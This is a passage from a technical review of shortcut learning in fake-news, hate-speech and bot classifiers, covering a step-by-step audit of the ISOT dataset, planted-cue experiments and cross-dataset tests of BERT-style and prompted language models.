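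Haroon attributes the lower score to article length. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and real ones 35, while both classes in Notri-Fact average 160 to 170, so a model that had learned to label long articles as fake would label nearly everything in Notri-Fact as fake. This explanation fits the predictions, but the one experiment on length gives it little support. Capping every Ax-to-Grind article at 50 words before training lowered the in-dataset score only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model didn't need the long articles to do well.

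The cap doesn't refute the explanation either, because the capped model could still have used length. At least half of the articles were already shorter than 50 words, and a long fake article cut to exactly 50 words is still longer than the average real one. Haroon also didn't test the capped model on Notri-Fact, where the failure occurred.

Three experiments would test the explanation properly:

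- Cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words and run the original model on them again. If length is the cause, it should call far fewer of them fake.
- Join three or four real Ax-to-Grind articles into one text of about 117 words. The content is still real, so if the model now says "fake", length is the likely reason.
- Train one model on Ax-to-Grind articles chosen so that both classes have the same range of lengths, and another on equally many articles chosen at random. If only the random sample produces a model that calls nearly all of Notri-Fact fake, the difference in length caused the failure.

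Cutting an article also removes content, and joining articles creates an odd text, so it would be risky to rely on either method alone. Søgaard and colleagues used a simpler design, training on short texts and testing on long ones, but this would only show that length matters somehow. It would not rule out other explanations, such as topic. The most frequent words in Ax-to-Grind are about politics, while Notri-Fact has a lot of cricket and film.

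### Changing the cue alone

The best evidence that a classifier depends on a cue comes from changing only that cue and checking whether the prediction changes. In the four-feature example, reversing the platform cue changes the prediction whenever the content features disagree with each other, which happens in 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 48% of posts. The content-only vote never changes, so this test separates the two classifiers much more clearly than a random held-out split does. It also needs no labels.

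With real posts, the builder might delete "Edit:" from forum posts and add it to microblog posts. People should confirm that the edit leaves the right label unchanged. The builder also needs a control edit, such as adding another neutral word in the same place, because classifiers sometimes change their answer after any edit. If "Edit:" changes 20% of predictions and the neutral word changes 3%, the classifier is using "Edit:". Cues such as tone are harder to test this way because rewriting a post in a different tone usually changes its content too.

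A classifier can depend on a cue that did not cause its score to fall. If "Edit:" appears with the same class just as often on the new platform, relying on it doesn't lower the score there. The builder therefore also has to count how often the cue matches the class in each dataset, then retrain without the cue. If the cue caused the fall, the retrained classifier should do better on the new data than the original did, even if its in-dataset score is lower.

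## A complete audit of one dataset, step by step

The checks in the previous sections come from studies of different datasets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, ran most of them on one dataset, so we can see how their results relate. The dataset, ISOT or "Fake and Real News", contains news articles, not social media posts, but its two classes come from different sources, as in many collections of posts.

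ISOT contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The label depends on the publisher, so it is a proxy for whether an article is true. Researchers routinely report scores above 0.98 on ISOT, although judging whether a claim is true usually takes evidence from outside the text.

Verma used simple models because their weights are easy to inspect. The features are single words and word pairs, with rarer ones counting for more. Verma used a logistic regression for the checks on the text itself. For the later tests, Verma compared four linear classifiers and kept the one with the best validation score. On a random held-out split of the cleaned corpus, this classifier had an F1 of 0.991 (all F1 scores from this audit are for the fake class). Out of 7,766 articles, it labelled 24 real ones as fake and 44 fake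 ones as real. The runner-up performed almost equally well. The two classifiers disagreed on only 19 articles, of which one classifier got 11 right and the other 8.

### Cues that are easy to remove

For the first check, Verma trained a classifier on only ISOT's subject field, and it reached an F1 of 1.000. Real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while fake ones have six others, including "politics" and "left-news", so the label can always be determined from the subject. This doesn't affect studies that used only the text, but it invalidates any score from a model that received the subject field.

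Even someone looking for the problem can easily overlook it. *FakeSwarm* (2023) reports that articles beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and describes removing such source information. It also lists the subjects of both classes, but concludes that they do not help distinguish real news from fake.

Dates can also reveal the label. Verma found 2,926 fake articles, about one in eight, dated outside the period the real articles cover. A classifier with access to the date could label all of these correctly without using their text.

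In the text itself, the agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels an article real if it contains the name and fake otherwise would be right about 99.6% of the time. Its F1 would be about 0.996, slightly higher than the 0.9935 that logistic regression got from the full uncleaned text. Verma removed the opening line that gives the city and agency, and then every other mention of the agency.

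Duplicates were the last of the obvious problems. On a random split of the uncleaned corpus, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training data. These are the results of removing the agency name and the duplicates:

| What the logistic regression received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Title and body without the agency name | 0.9886 |
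| Title and body without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and body without either | 0.9814 |

The 1.2-point drop in the last row measures only the effect of removing the agency name and the duplicates. Verma attributes it to removing all three problems, but the uncleaned text in the second row already excludes the subject field. Because the score started so close to its maximum, the drop almost tripled the distance from a perfect score, from 0.0065 to 0.0186.

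At least 19.4% of the test articles had a copy in the training data, and Verma looked only for exact copies. Removing duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, so the classifier would have got nearly all of the copied articles right anyway. Verma's further claim that roughly a fifth of the test score reflects memorised text is therefore too strong. Mu and colleagues' near copies of rumours led to the same conclusion.

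### What the cleaned text still gives away

An F1 of 0.98 is still implausibly high for judging truth from text alone. To find out what the classifier was using, Verma first reduced the training data. F1 was 0.933 with 543 articles (2% of the training set), 0.870 with 271 and 0.680 with 135. The last score is only slightly above the 0.63 from labelling everything fake, so most of the learning happened between 135 and 543 articles. Training on all 27,177 articles, fifty times as many, added less than five points.

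The choice of features hardly mattered either. Across nine versions with different vocabularies and weightings, F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984. A vocabulary of 5,000 terms did slightly better than one of 175,406. A classifier using only titles reached an F1 of 0.927, similar to the success of the hypothesis-only classifiers in language inference.

Next, Verma ranked the single words by the size of their weights and deleted the strongest ones, along with every word pair that contained them:

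| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the Waseem and Hovy corpus, macro F1 fell by almost six points. On ISOT, deleting 1,000 words had about the same effect. Removing a list of suspicious words therefore can't clean ISOT, because many other words carry the same information.

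These results don't prove that the classifier relies on a shortcut, because a genuine sign of the class could also be easy to learn and spread over many words, as insults are in a dataset of explicit abuse. The words that counted most are better evidence. "Said" and the names of weekdays counted towards real, and are typical of agency reports ("officials said on Tuesday"). "Video", "watch", "featured image" and "Getty Images" counted towards fake, and come from the way websites present articles. None of these words has much to do with whether an article is true.

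Verma also checked the program by shuffling the labels at random and repeating the whole procedure. ROC-AUC was 0.497, about what guessing gives, so the high scores don't come from a programming error that leaks test labels into training.

### New topics and later dates

Verma then divided the cleaned corpus in two other ways. For the topic-disjoint split, the training data consisted of real articles on US politics and fake articles labelled "News", "politics" or "left-news". The test data contained real world news and fake articles labelled "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east". The chronological split tested on the latest 20% of articles from the period that both classes cover. The best linear classifier got these results:

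| | Random | Topic-disjoint | Chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fake articles in the test | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| Precision | 0.993 | 0.701 | 0.967 |
| Recall | 0.988 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.977 |
| F1 after resampling to 46.1% fake | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.991 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 0.9993 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |

The chronological split had almost no effect once the class prior was the same. Verma attributes this to publishers' house styles changing little over those years, which let the shortcut work as well on later articles as on earlier ones. A builder who ran only this test would have concluded that the classifier was robust.

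The topic-disjoint split exposed a weakness, but it is an incomplete test because every real article in it still comes from Reuters. A classifier that recognises agency style therefore keeps much of its advantage. Verma acknowledges that the subject labels reflect topic, section and time of collection at once, so the fall could come from any of these. A test with real articles from another publisher might well produce a larger fall.

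### How much of the fall is due to the prior

F1 fell by 18.4 points on the topic-disjoint split, but the share of fake articles also fell from 46.1% to 11.9%. To separate the two effects, Verma kept all the fake test articles, randomly sampled enough real ones to restore the 46.1% share, and calculated F1 again. F1 averaged 0.943 over 20 draws.

The published precision and recall are enough to check this figure. Rearranging the precision formula from the previous section gives the false-positive rate:

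f = r · π/(1 − π) · (1 − precision)/precision = 0.950 × 0.135 × 0.426 = 0.055.

The classifier thus flagged about 5.5% of the real articles, or roughly 530 of 9,700. On the random split it had flagged 24 of 4,186, or 0.6%. With a recall of 0.950, a false-positive rate of 0.055 and a prior of 46.1%, F1 is 0.943, the same as Verma's average. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* includes a similar comparison on credit-card fraud, where the formula gave nearly the same values as the average of 1,000 random draws. A reader can therefore make this correction without the data for any paper that reports precision, recall and the class prior.

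Verma concludes that the prior and a badly placed cut-off explain most of the fall in F1. For the prior, this depends on which change one makes first. The same formula gives F1 for all four combinations of error rates and priors:

| | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Error rates from the topic-disjoint split | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Most of the 18.4-point drop comes from the combination of the new prior and the higher error rates. Starting from the top left, changing only the prior lowers the score by 1.7 points, and the higher error rates then lower it by another 16.6. Starting from the bottom right, restoring the old prior recovers 13.6 points. The prior has a larger effect in the second calculation because a tenfold increase in false alarms lowers the score much more when real articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one. Reporting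 the change in each error rate is therefore clearer than attributing a fixed share of the drop to the prior.

The best possible cut-off for the topic-disjoint articles would have raised F1 from 0.807 to 0.889. Finding it requires labels from the test set, so 0.889 is an upper limit on the F1 that moving the cut-off could achieve.

### Average precision depends on the prior

Average precision doesn't depend on the cut-off, but it does depend on the prior, as the previous section showed. Verma treats it as independent of both, and so presents its fall from 0.9995 to 0.9475 as the genuine loss. Verma's own chronological test shows the effect of the prior on a small scale, since average precision lost 0.3 points there while ROC-AUC barely changed.

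Part of the 5.2-point loss therefore comes from the change in the prior, and a rough calculation suggests that this could be the larger part. If the classifier's scores for each class follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give a ROC-AUC of 0.987, average precision is about 0.94 (close to the reported figure) when 11.9% of articles are fake and about 0.98 when 46.1% are. Under these assumptions, the loss at a constant prior would be less than two points.

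Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, describes how to avoid the assumption by using the classifier's own false-positive rate at each level of recall to recalculate precision for the desired class ratio. In a test on artificial data, the predicted curve agreed well with one measured on a test set with ten negatives for every positive. Verma could also have calculated average precision on the resampled test sets already made for F1.

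The classifier's ROC-AUC fell, so it did get worse at ranking articles. The chance that it rates a random real article as more suspicious than a random fake one rose from 0.05% to 1.3%. Verma is right that there was a loss, but 5.2 points is not a good measure of it.

### A validation score of 0.9995

Verma repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using the same articles and splits. On the random split it did better than the linear classifier, with an F1 of 0.9993. On the topic-disjoint split it did far worse:

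| Topic-disjoint split | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on validation articles | 0.993 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on test articles | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1 after resampling to 46.1% fake | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| F1 with the best possible cut-off | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.987 | 0.965 |

DistilBERT found almost every fake article but also labelled about 77% of the real ones fake. Verma trained it with five random seeds, and the test F1 averaged 0.26, compared with 0.21 for labelling every article fake. The validation F1 was close to 1 each time. Validation didn't reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles. Anyone choosing between the two models by validation score would have picked DistilBERT, even though it failed on the test set.

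Most of this collapse comes from the cut-off. DistilBERT still ranked the articles fairly well, and the best cut-off would have raised F1 to 0.80. But the linear classifier ranked them better, with a higher average precision than any of the five DistilBERT runs. Both models were tested on the same articles, so the prior doesn't distort that comparison.

Verma concludes that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. However, the linear classifier received only letters, while DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits. Verma argues that this helped DistilBERT and so can't explain why it did worse on new topics. But it could explain the result, because an agency and a website also punctuate and write numbers differently, which may have given DistilBERT more shortcuts. Training DistilBERT on the letters-only text would show whether the extra characters were responsible.

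### Testing outside the corpus

Verma trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a collection of statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated individually. The test set has 1,267 statements, and Verma merged PolitiFact's six ratings into real and fake. ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. On a test set this size, random guessing would score between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of cases. The classifiers did slightly better, but all were less accurate than labeling every statement real.

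This result is hard to attribute to a change of source alone. LIAR statements average 18 words, while ISOT articles average 415. The statements are also political claims rather than news reports, and their labels concern the claim rather than the publisher. Verma notes the differences in length and format and rules out the possibility that the classifiers knew none of the words, but the check requires only one familiar word per statement. Without a reference model trained on LIAR, we also can't tell how well any classifier can judge these statements from their wording.

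Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, ran the test with whole articles, which makes it a fairer comparison. They trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on two other collections, one from a 2018 competition on the website Kaggle and one called FakeNewsNet. They also trained a reference model on each collection. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Test articles | BERT trained on ISOT | BERT trained on the same collection |
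|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Kaggle | 0.354 | 0.631 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.224 | 0.768 |

The Kaggle articles are hard to classify even for a model trained on them, so the fall in that row is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A transferable skill could raise scores more on FakeNewsNet, where the model trained on ISOT scored 54 points below the reference model. However, FakeNewsNet is mostly about entertainment, while ISOT and the Kaggle collection are mostly about politics, so the topic changed as well.

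On the Kaggle articles, the model's accuracy of 0.548 and macro F1 of 0.354 are exactly the scores it would get by giving every article the same label, if that label were right 54.8% of the time. On FakeNewsNet, its accuracy of 0.285 is close to the share of fake articles, about 25%, so it probably labelled nearly everything fake. DistilBERT made the same mistake on Verma's topic-disjoint split. We would expect these results if the models had learned to recognise Reuters articles and label everything else fake.

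### Unseen publishers

No split of ISOT can show how a classifier handles real news from an unfamiliar publisher, because all the real articles come from one agency. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, could test this because their two collections covered 130 and 1,390 news sites. Articles were again labeled by site. They tested existing classifiers on random articles, on later articles, and on articles from sites that were missing from the training data. For the last test, they held out a random tenth of the sites and repeated this ten times.

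One classifier, which used the most frequent words and word pairs, had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on random articles from the 130 sites and 0.72 on articles from unseen sites. Bozarth and Budak had already deleted about 4,100 names and phrases that identify news sites, but they suggest that house style remained. The New York Times, for instance, refers to the president as "Mr." The result agrees with Verma's finding that deleting words doesn't remove the shortcut. The 25-point loss is much larger than the 1.2 points of ROC-AUC that Verma's linear classifier lost on new topics. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets and classifiers differ, but they fit the suspicion that a topic-disjoint split of ISOT is too easy.

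A classifier based on style and psychological word categories was steadier. On the collection with 1,390 sites, its ROC-AUC was 0.80 on random articles, 0.82 on later ones and 0.73 on unseen sites. The ranking of classifiers also depended on the measure. On the same unseen sites, another classifier ranked second of five by ROC-AUC but fourth by F1.

Bozarth and Budak also broke down the errors by type of site, which Verma could not do. All five classifiers wrongly flagged articles from conservative-leaning mainstream sites more often than those from liberal-leaning ones, and four of the five wrongly flagged articles from small sites more often than those from large ones. An average score can hide such differences, even when the test uses unseen sites.

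### Running the audit on another dataset

The audit is cheap. Verma's linear experiments took about 12 minutes on one ordinary processor, and a single run of the DistilBERT tests took about 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics card. For a dataset of social media posts, the steps are:

1. **Hide the text.** Train a classifier on each other field alone, such as forum, date, language or number of replies. If one of them predicts the label well, leave it out of the model and look for traces of it in the text.
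2. **Test one-word rules.** For each platform name, forum name and standard phrase, count the posts in each class that contain it, then score the rule "this word means this class". *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) offers automated tools that look for predictive keywords and time cues, and it flags a dozen misinformation datasets for their keywords.
3. **Count copies before deleting them.** Report the share of test posts that also appear in the training data, and the score with and without them. Include near copies.
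4. **Shuffle the labels.** Repeat the whole procedure with random labels. A ROC-AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the code leaks information.
5. **Train on very little.** Use 1% or 2% of the training posts, then only the first few words of each post. A high score on a task that people find difficult is a reason to inspect the strongest words.
6. **Delete the strongest words and retrain.** Try 10, 100 and 1,000. If the score falls quickly, a few cues matter a great deal. If it falls slowly, filtering words won't solve the problem.
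7. **Hold out whole sources.** Keep all posts from some forums, accounts or platforms for the test, with both classes on each side of the split. If each class has only one source, collect posts from others before trusting any score. Add a topic-disjoint and a chronological split where the data allow it.
8. **Report error rates with every score.** For each test, give the class prior, recall, false-positive rate and ROC-AUC. Recalculate F1 and average precision at one common prior before comparing tests.
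9. **Test on a separate dataset of the same kind.** Choose posts of similar length, labelled by similar rules, and train a reference model on them. Check how many posts the original classifier puts in each class, because a model that gives nearly all of them the same label may need only a new cut-off.

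## Which models rely on shortcuts

In Verma's audit, DistilBERT did much worse than a linear classifier on new topics, but the two models received different versions of the text. Researchers have to give all models the same cue to find out whether some are more prone to shortcuts than others.

### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue experiment, researchers pick a feature that has nothing to do with the class and build training data in which it matches the class as often as they like. They can insert a word, have a language model rewrite the texts in another style, or select existing posts that already fit the pattern. They then test the classifier on texts where the cue matches the class as before, is unrelated to it, or points to the wrong class. Ideally, a control classifier trains on equally many texts without the planted link. The harm done by the cue is then

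A(control, unrelated) − A(planted, unrelated),

where A is accuracy, the first term in each bracket is the training data and the second is the test data.

The platform, the period, the labelling rules and the class prior stay the same, so the cue is the only likely cause of a difference. A cross-dataset test changes most of these at once. Editing a cue only in the test posts, as described earlier, shows whether a trained classifier uses it, while planting the cue in the training posts shows whether a given model would learn it.

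Many studies report only the drop in accuracy from the original pattern to the reversed one, which usually overstates the drop to expect on a new platform. In the four-feature example, accuracy falls by 21.6 points when the platform cue becomes uninformative and by another 21.6 points when it reverses.

Testing a model with a planted cue does not show how much it relies on that cue in natural data. A model may learn a cue that matches the class every time but make little use of the same cue when it matches only as often as it does in real posts.

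### Words, styles and subjects

Zhou and colleagues planted seven kinds of cue in texts, including the formal and casual rewritings described earlier. They put five of the cues into Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and into Reddit comments labelled with one of four emotions. For the simplest cue, they deleted "honestly" everywhere, then added it to a third of the amused comments, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones, leaving the neutral ones without it. For another, they opened each text with a sentence naming the country or city where the reviewer supposedly wrote it. They put the other two cues into beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for how the beer feels in the mouth. One was an added passage about the beer's smell or look, and the other was an added opinion of the smell that agreed with the rating.

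These are the macro F1 scores (out of 100) of BERT and of Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, both fine-tuned on the planted data:

| Planted cue | BERT, same pattern | BERT, reversed | Llama 3, same pattern | Llama 3, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (emotions) | 83.4 | 35.3 | 71.4 | 48.5 |
| Any of 15 synonyms (emotions) | 82.6 | 48.9 | 76.5 | 57.4 |
| Country or city (emotions) | 84.5 | 41.8 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
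| Formal or casual wording (emotions) | 80.5 | 31.3 | 73.5 | 42.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (emotions) | 64.2 | 19.2 | 56.9 | 20.2 |
| Smell or look (beer) | 78.6 | 65.8 | 72.1 | 70.2 |
| Opinion of the smell (beer) | 90.5 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 44.1 |

None of the countries or cities in the test texts appeared in the training texts. BERT's score still halved when the pattern reversed, so it had learned the general difference between countries and cities. Deleting every place name in the training data by hand would not have protected the classifier against new names if any trace of the category remained.

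Across all 12 combinations of cue and dataset, BERT lost 33 points on average when the pattern reversed. Llama 2 7B lost 11, Llama 2 13B lost 16 and Llama 3 8B lost 15. The 13B model's average falls to 13 without one 56-point drop that was not statistically significant. The Llama models, all larger than BERT, depended less on the planted cues, but among them neither size nor a newer version consistently reduced the loss. All three lost between 31 and 37 points on the emotion texts when the cue was one of the two styles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may pick up subtle features more easily, including shortcuts.

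A language model did the style rewriting, and Zhou and colleagues concede that it may have changed the correct label of some lukewarm reviews. This problem would lower the scores on both patterns, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

### Misinformation detectors

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested seven misinformation detectors on 16 datasets. In one experiment, they created a shortcut by selecting which texts to train on, without changing the texts themselves. They used separate classifiers to label each text's sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how unpredictable its wording is to a language model). For example, a training set might contain mostly negative misinformation and positive real news, and the test set the opposite. As a control, they trained on a random set of the same size.

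The table gives the accuracy of a detector built on DeBERTa, a transformer from the same family as BERT, for PHEME and for a 2024 collection from Kaggle:

| Planted cue | PHEME, control | PHEME, planted | Kaggle, control | Kaggle, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.7 | 31.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Style | 85.4 | 70.7 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Topic | 79.7 | 64.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Perplexity | 82.5 | 42.1 | 100 | 98.6 |

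The test sets seem to have been tiny, since accuracies of 89.7% and 31.0% match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29, so only the large differences mean much. The Kaggle results may be less reassuring than they look, because a detector can also resist a planted cue when the dataset already contains a stronger shortcut, such as the Reuters style in ISOT.

PHEME also shows the limits of the method. In the original dataset, rumours and other posts are similar in sentiment, style, topic and perplexity. A detector trained on it would therefore gain little from using sentiment, even though DeBERTa readily used sentiment when Wan and colleagues made it predictive of the label.

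In the other experiment, Llama 3 8B rewrote the texts to plant the cue. These are average accuracies over the 16 datasets, with the planted cue reversed in the test:

| Planted cue | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted | BERT, trained | DeBERTa, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 51.9 | 52.6 | 9.1 | 19.2 |
| Formal or informal tone | 54.3 | 56.4 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
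| Simple or complex words | 54.3 | 56.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Younger or older author | 54.5 | 53.8 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

An accuracy of 7% on a two-class task is far worse than guessing. The trained detectors had learned to recognise the planted attribute almost perfectly and to ignore whether the text was true. Training on the sentiment version made DeBERTa up to 26.7% more accurate on two unrelated sentiment datasets. The author's age had little effect because Llama 3 failed to plant it. Annotators who read the rewritten texts could hardly tell the author's supposed age or gender.

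The prompted models lost at most 11% of their accuracy, and Wan and colleagues conclude that these models are robust. The small loss is weak evidence for this, because the models' accuracies were between 54% and 59%, close to chance, and random guessing would lose no accuracy. A detector using only the planted cue would be more accurate than the prompted Llama 3 if the cue matched the class in more than about 59% of texts. Both prompted models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

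### Bot detectors

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, planted cues in three Twitter bot datasets by selecting accounts, without editing any tweets. For the sentiment cue, the training set might contain cheerful bots and gloomy humans. They did the same with emotion, topic and the values people express, such as achievement or conformity. The detector read five tweets per account through RoBERTa, and every set had equal numbers of bots and humans. This study has both a proper control and a test with the cue unrelated to the class, so we can calculate the harm directly:

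| Cue and dataset | Control, unrelated | Planted, unrelated | Planted, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, cresci-2015 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 56.5 |
| Sentiment, cresci-2017 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 28.7 |
| Sentiment, twibot-2020 | 68.5 | 52.3 | 5.1 |
| Topic, cresci-2015 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| Topic, cresci-2017 | 88.5 | 75.7 | 58.7 |
| Topic, twibot-2020 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 16.4 |

On twibot-2020, the sentiment cue left the detector little better than guessing. If the cue happens to match the class for half the accounts in the "unrelated" test, the detector's accuracy on that half must have been about 2 × 52.3 − 5.1 = 99.5%. A random held-out split of the planted data would contain only accounts like these, so the detector would have scored about 99.5% on it despite hardly being able to tell bots from people. The control would have scored 68.5%.

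Averaged over the two cues, the detector lost about 20 points on cresci-2017, 16 on twibot-2020 and 9 on cresci-2015. The loss on twibot-2020 is proportionally the largest, because even the control was only about 18 points better than guessing there. The detector kept more of its ability on the other two datasets, but this is not necessarily a good sign, because an old shortcut may have been competing with the new one in cresci-2017, where Hays and colleagues found that the word "earthquake" almost separates the classes.

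A bot detector that used the follower network as well as the tweets also failed, scoring 6.0% on twibot-2020 when the sentiment cue was reversed. As with PHEME, the natural link between cue and label may be weak, since Zheng and colleagues found little difference between the topics of bots and humans in cresci-2017.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

All the trained classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, which means they estimate P(y | x), the probability of a class given the text. A generative classifier instead learns what texts of each class look like, by estimating P(x | y), the probability of the text given the class. It then picks the class with the largest P(x | y) · P(y). Some researchers, working mostly with images, have argued that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

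Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They began with artificial numbers, so that they could compare two networks of almost the same size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) trained the same way. A cue matched the class 90% of the time. The discriminative network was more accurate at every amount of training data, both overall and in its worst group (the combination of class and cue where a classifier does worst). The generative network also fell close to chance when the researchers added more columns of pure noise, so some of its weakness comes from having to model every input, shortcut or not.

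In another experiment, a language model rewrote film reviews in Generation Z slang or Shakespearean style. In the training data, 90% of positive reviews were in one style and 90% of negative reviews were in the other. BERT was right on about 27% of the reviews in the group it classified least accurately. GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, was right on almost none of the reviews in its own worst group. One plausible reason is that a generative classifier adds up evidence from every word. Shakespearean style affects most of the words in a review, while the opinion may depend on one or two.

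Kasa and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of about 0.90 for both models. That figure can't come from the test they describe, in which styles are random. Each of the four groups would then hold about a quarter of the reviews, so a model that failed one group completely could reach an overall accuracy of only about 0.75. The 0.90 probably comes from reviews with the training pattern, where a classifier that looked only at style would score exactly 0.90.

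Their evidence from real comments is weaker. It comes from CivilComments, a large set of public comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. The smallest generative model had an accuracy of 0.886 and a worst-group accuracy of zero, which they describe as a complete failure. But labelling every comment harmless would give exactly the same accuracy and F1, so the zero doesn't show whether the model relied on group names. Among the pretrained models, worst-group accuracy was 0.448 for BERT and 0.328 for the generative GPT-2. A hybrid, which trains like a generative model but predicts the label in one step after reading the text, did better than BERT at two sizes and worse at two others. These results show that generative classifiers are not immune to shortcuts, but they don't show that generative classifiers are generally worse on social media posts.

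### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

A prompted language model isn't trained on the classifier builder's posts, so it can't learn from them to associate abuse with a particular forum. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from *xList-Hate*, a February 2026 study that compared eight language models with four encoders (BERT and similar models) on five hate speech datasets. The study fine-tuned each model separately on each of three datasets and tested it on all five. It also prompted the language models for a yes or no answer without fine-tuning them.

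The table shows ROC-AUC, averaged over the three training datasets. A prompted model has no training dataset, so its first figure is its average score on the same three datasets.

| Classifier | Same dataset | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.860 | 0.698 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.878 | 0.733 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.926 | 0.876 |
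| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.724 | 0.784 |
| Gemma 3 12B, checklist | 0.860 | 0.868 |

The prompted model scores far below the encoders on the dataset they were trained on, but above them on all the other datasets. A builder who compared them on a random held-out split would choose an encoder, which would probably do worse than the prompted model on a new platform.

The fine-tuned Gemma beats both in both columns. This pattern isn't limited to large models, since even a fine-tuned Llama 3 with one billion parameters scored 0.79 to 0.85 on the other datasets. But Mistral 24B, fine-tuned on the HateXplain dataset, had a ROC-AUC of 0.924 there and 0.524 on the test sentences of HateCheck, which is close to guessing. The instruction-tuned version of the same model had scored 0.877 on HateCheck with only a prompt. This one failure could be due to an unstable training run, but it shows that fine-tuning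 can destroy an ability that a model had before.

These tests compare performance across datasets, so the differences reflect changes in label definition and difficulty as well as shortcuts. But the tests with planted cues gave a similar result. When the cues were reversed, the performance of fine-tuned Llama models fell less than half as much as BERT's.

The last row of the table shows the study's own method. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, uses a slur, or merely quotes hateful language. The model receives each question separately, and none mentions hate speech as the final label. A small decision tree, trained on labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a decision. The tree's only input is these answers, so it can't use a forum's name or a typical sign-off. It can still learn a shortcut from the answers,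 though. If nearly every post about a minority in the training data is hateful, the tree may learn to flag any post for which the model answers "yes" to the question about protected groups.

*xList-Hate* presents the checklist as more robust than fine-tuning, mainly on the basis of relative AUC, which divides the score on another dataset by the score on the training dataset. A classifier can therefore get a high relative AUC by doing badly on its training dataset. The highest in the study, 194%, belongs to a DeBERTa model that scored 0.149 on its training dataset and 0.288 on the others. Both scores are much worse than guessing, so the training had plainly failed. In absolute terms, the checklist beat fine-tuning of the same model on the other datasets in only 8 of 24 comparisons.

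The checklist outperforms a direct prompt by 0.05 to 0.17 with Gemma 3 12B, although the decision tree learned from labelled posts and the direct prompt had none. The checklist also needs ten model calls per post. At the study's speed of 0.7 seconds per post on one graphics card, a million posts would take about eight days.

### Training on many datasets

Fine-tuning a model on many datasets might teach it the task instead of the peculiarities of one dataset. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 36 English hate speech datasets with about 650,000 examples. They rewrote every dataset as questions and answers and tested the model on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. They also trained nine more versions, each leaving out a different one of those nine datasets.

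Average scores over the 17 tasks were 50.4 for the prompted model, 56.4 for the version without the test dataset and 70.3 for the version with it. Some of these tasks have categories that appear in only one dataset, so a model can hardly guess them. The five main yes-or-no tasks are a fairer comparison (macro F1):

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B, prompted | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Qwen3-4B, trained on other datasets | Qwen3-4B, trained on all |
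|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| HASOC19 (hateful or offensive) | 71.5 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval19 (women and immigrants) | 58.1 | 66.8 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| OffensEval20 (offensive) | 80.8 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Average | 67.4 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

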